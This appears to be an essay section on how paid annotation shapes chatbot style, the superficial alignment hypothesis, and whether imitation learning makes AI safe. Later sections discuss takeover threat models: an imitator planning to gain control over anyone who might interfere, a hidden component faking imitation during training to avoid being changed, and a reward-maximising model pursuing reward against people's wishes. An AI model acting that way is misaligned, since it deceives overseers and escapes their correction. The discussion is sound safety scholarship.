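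Reward models can also favour features of writing that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, such features, including padding, had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Later training can therefore strengthen an inherited habit, although it can also weaken one that the developer has noticed, as Meta tried to do with Llama's lecturing.

### If fine-tuning mainly selects a style

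Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If they are right, annotators' demonstrations can't do much damage to what a chatbot knows, because that knowledge comes from text people wrote for their own reasons.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, without any preference comparisons between answers. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65%. LIMA could hold a conversation without having seen one in fine-tuning, and adding 30 handwritten conversations made it much better at this.

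Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that the hypothesis fits style better than reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on school maths problems and sorted its mistakes by type. About 100 examples were enough to fix most of the formatting errors, but reasoning errors continued to fall as the researchers added thousands more. (They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and benefits if more data helps.)

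They also compared two versions of the model, each trained on 1,000 examples. The version trained on LIMA's examples solved 14.7% of the maths problems, while the version trained on maths solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the LIMA version's answer for 84.4% of the problems and the maths version's for only 0.24%. It evidently favoured answers that sounded like a helpful assistant's. LIMA's original evidence also consisted largely of judgments about which answer was better, so it may have measured style more than ability.

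*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest. The superficial part accounted for much of alignment's effect, especially on safety and toxicity, but not all of it.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the idea more precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The program may use a pretrained model, whose size doesn't count toward the program's length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

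Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, roughly the size of 25,000 words of plain text, were enough for strong performance on some tasks. But for models that had only been pretrained, reaching the best scores could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training, the stages after pretraining, reduced the size needed by several orders of magnitude. It may add little knowledge, but it makes what the model already knows much easier to use.

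Even if the hypothesis is entirely right, it gives little reason to expect a model to avoid the distortions of paid writing. Haste, copied examples and review rules mostly affect an answer's length, opening, hedging and tone, which are the features that fine-tuning teaches, according to the hypothesis. A distortion can also take very little information to specify, since the instruction "restate the question first" is under 30 bytes. A model that can learn to converse from 30 good conversations may well learn a stilted style from the same number of stilted ones.

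### When task-shaped writing is what the developer wants

Perhaps an assistant shouldn't talk like a neighbour. A neighbour who is asked about rice left out overnight can just say "I wouldn't", because they know who is asking and can explain if the person looks doubtful. An assistant is usually answering a stranger, who may need the reason as well as the advice. The task of writing for an assistant therefore changes the answer a person would give, but arguably for the better.

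Whether such a change is a fault depends on what the annotators are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles, in which annotators' judgments count for different reasons. An annotator who extends the designers' judgment should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. An annotator who provides evidence tells the designers something they don't know, about the facts or about a community's views, so it would be irrational for them to ignore the answer. A group of annotators with authority has some right to settle the question, whether or not the designers agree, because it represents the public.

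Coyne recommends choosing a role for each kind of question, since one method won't suit them all. The last column below applies this to a guide that tells annotators which answer to give:

| Question | Recommended role | Effect of the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | Intended |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | Useful if the guide is right, but it can hide what experts know |
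| Is it offensive to repeat a swear word from a song? | Evidence about a community's views | A fault, because it replaces those views |
| Should the assistant say who won a disputed election? | Authority | A fault, because it takes the decision away from the public |

The usual quality checks don't suit every annotation role. Gold questions, which compare annotators' answers with the designers' own, work for annotators who are meant to apply the designers' judgment to new examples. In a survey of what a community finds offensive, they would penalise people for disagreeing with the designers, even though the survey needs to record that disagreement.

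Some projects mix the roles. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, but OpenAI also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which suggests it wanted evidence. In 2022 Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel. A developer can also describe its data as the public's judgment while keeping control of the answers. Coyne warns that this makes the developer seem less responsible for the harm its model does.

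No such defence applies to patterns caused by haste, because an annotator who picks at random doesn't extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence or represent anyone. Accidental patterns can also reduce accuracy, which matters regardless of how an assistant should sound. After training on all of Quoref's questions, the smaller T5 model scored 86.7 on questions with the dominant "name" pattern and 73.1 on the rest, though some of the gap may be because the other questions were harder.

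The data alone can't show which changes are faults. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a method for reducing the influence of annotators' biases, but someone must first specify which features of an answer count as bias rather than quality. Comparisons can reveal that one annotator likes long answers more than another does. But if all the annotators like them, the comparisons look the same whether long answers are better or the annotators share a bias toward length.

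### Whether users want human-like text

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, tested the assumption that users want an assistant to sound human. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2 to compare how probable a text is as the words of a person and as the words of a thing:

HumT = log [ P(text with "he said" or "she said") / P(text with "it said") ]

"Hello!" gets a positive score for human-likeness and a string of computer code a negative one. In five collections of comparisons, the preferred answers were on average 1% to 4% less human-like than the rejected ones. In one collection, the preferred replies to greetings were 3% more human-like, but that difference could be due to chance.

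These are small differences, and many of the rejected answers had other faults. One chatbot, asked its age, replied "i am 30 years old", which sounds human but is false. For a more direct test, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human and had people on Prolific compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The less human-like answer won 40% of the time and the original 36%, which was not a significant difference. The evidence therefore shows that users don't generally insist on a human tone, but only weakly that they dislike one. (The Prolific study was itself a paid comparison, though votes from a public chatbot-comparison site also leaned 1% towards the less human-like answers.)

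An answer can also be more human-like by this measure without sounding natural. "Happy to help!" makes an answer more human-like, but it is a stock chatbot phrase, and a friend who knows the capital of Malawi would probably just say "Lilongwe". Participants who preferred the less human-like answers often said those answers were less wordy and more to the point. Some disliked a machine apologising when it can't feel sorry.

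Chatbots' answers scored higher than ordinary web text, so Cheng and colleagues suspect that the tone comes from post-training rather than pretraining. Users who object to it may be objecting to habits of assistant writing, some of which came from annotators. The finding is a good reason not to make chatbots chattier, but it doesn't show that users prefer task writing to the way people ordinarily talk.

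### Imitation as a route to safety

Some researchers value imitation because they think it would make advanced AI safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced model that imitates humans would very probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had it, so a model that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person. Since training pushes the model to be indistinguishable from people, they conclude that any account of it causing a catastrophe needs a careful defence at every step.

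The AI researcher David Krueger raised an objection in 2019. People plan, so a model that imitates them well has to learn something about planning. But "achieve this goal" is often simpler than "achieve this goal as a human would", which includes human limits on effort and ambition. A model biased towards simple explanations might learn to plan without those limits. For many goals, the most reliable plan would include gaining control over anyone who might interfere.

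Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit all its data, and that people never plan like this. Someone may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't take over the world to make sure it's right. A model that predicted such takeovers would fit human behaviour badly, and training would correct it.

Krueger called this "a very good argument" in an earlier online exchange with Cohen, *Just Imitate Humans?*, but was not sure it was decisive. Neural networks may learn through sudden insights that they refine later. A network might learn to plan in general before it learned how people limit their plans, and it could be dangerous until then.

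Krueger worries about imperfect imitators, whereas Cohen and Hutter's basic argument is about very good ones. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced model to correct its errors, but they don't say how good the imitation must be before anyone can rely on it. Paid demonstrations may be particularly poor material for learning human limits, because many are single answers to single prompts and show little of how a person pursues a goal over months or decides when to give up.

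Another objection is that a network could contain a part with its own goals. This part would imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then act differently once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part would contribute nothing during training except to approve the imitation. "A rock could do that," they write, and they argue that training should therefore replace it with something simpler or more useful. They acknowledge that the argument is not conclusive.

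The way people use an imitator could also make human history a less reliable guide. *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests running very many copies, each thinking much faster than a person does. Nobody has been in that position, so there is no record of how people behave in it. One participant in the exchange also doubted that people themselves are safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

### Which human, in which setting

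"Imitate a human" doesn't specify which human or what they are doing. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them pictures, videos and other files, and recording what they type in response. They would be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. This is also a task with chosen participants and a designed setting, so the model would learn how those people behave in that house. A commercial chatbot's demonstrations come from annotators who have a guide, a reviewer, often a time limit, and a client whose name they may not know.

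A model that imitates paid writing can be safe, in the sense that it won't do catastrophic things that no human would do, without being faithful to how people speak and what they value. For example, a chatbot that answers every question about leftovers with three stiff sentences on food storage is safe, but it doesn't talk the way people do. A model that faithfully copied the public's messages to BlenderBot 3 would often be abusive.

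Most distortions in paid data barely weaken the safety claim. An annotator who rushes, uses a template or copies the examples is still behaving like a person, and these habits don't lead people to take over the world. Text that annotators paste from a chatbot is a bigger problem. If 30% of the demonstrations come from a chatbot, the new model is partly imitating a machine, and we can't use human history to predict what that machine would do. The pasted text can be harmless in itself, such as advice about rice, but a developer who relies on the safety argument would need to know where its demonstrations came from.

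A model that is safe in this narrow sense could also misbehave in many ordinary ways. If it copied every keystroke of the retail expert Dzieza interviewed, it would learn to switch off the software that logs its hours and to use other chatbots to help with its work.

It is harder to claim that a model imitates people faithfully when its training data comes from paid writers. The call-centre recordings show that hired writers leave out much of what real callers say, even when their instructions ask for natural speech. For values, the claim is strongest where nearly everyone agrees, as the PluriHarms annotators did about plainly harmful requests, and weakest on borderline questions, where rewording a request can change a person's answer.

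### What else shapes current models

*REALM* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the standard first step in alignment, though it relies on older work for this, including the InstructGPT paper. By 2023, Meta had begun to shift annotators' time from writing answers to comparing them, because its fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, according to *Llama 2*. Data companies were still buying ideal answers from experts in 2026, often with rubrics. Developers publish too little to show how much of a leading chatbot's behaviour comes from copying hired writers.

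Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, so the model can find answers that nobody demonstrated. The scores may come from a reward model, a rubric or an automatic test, such as whether a program runs. This training doesn't necessarily remove habits the model learned earlier. If a maths test checks only the final number, the score doesn't discourage the model from restating the question first. If training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, two answers with the same score should stay as likely relative to each other as they were at the start. With a weaker penalty, the habit may change, but the score still doesn't favour ordinary speech.

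Written principles can replace some of the annotators' comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by principles that people have chosen. According to Coyne, choosing the principles extends the designers' judgment, while the model draws on its pretraining text to interpret words like "harmful". In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group that represents the public chooses the principles. In both methods, a model makes the individual judgments, so they don't come from tired annotators. But the principles are still instructions that somebody wrote, and the model that applies them may have learned from paid comparisons.

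Cohen and Hutter's argument applies less to models that depend less on imitation. They exclude reinforcement learning from their reassurance because a model that chooses its actions to maximise a reward may understand what people want and still pursue the reward.
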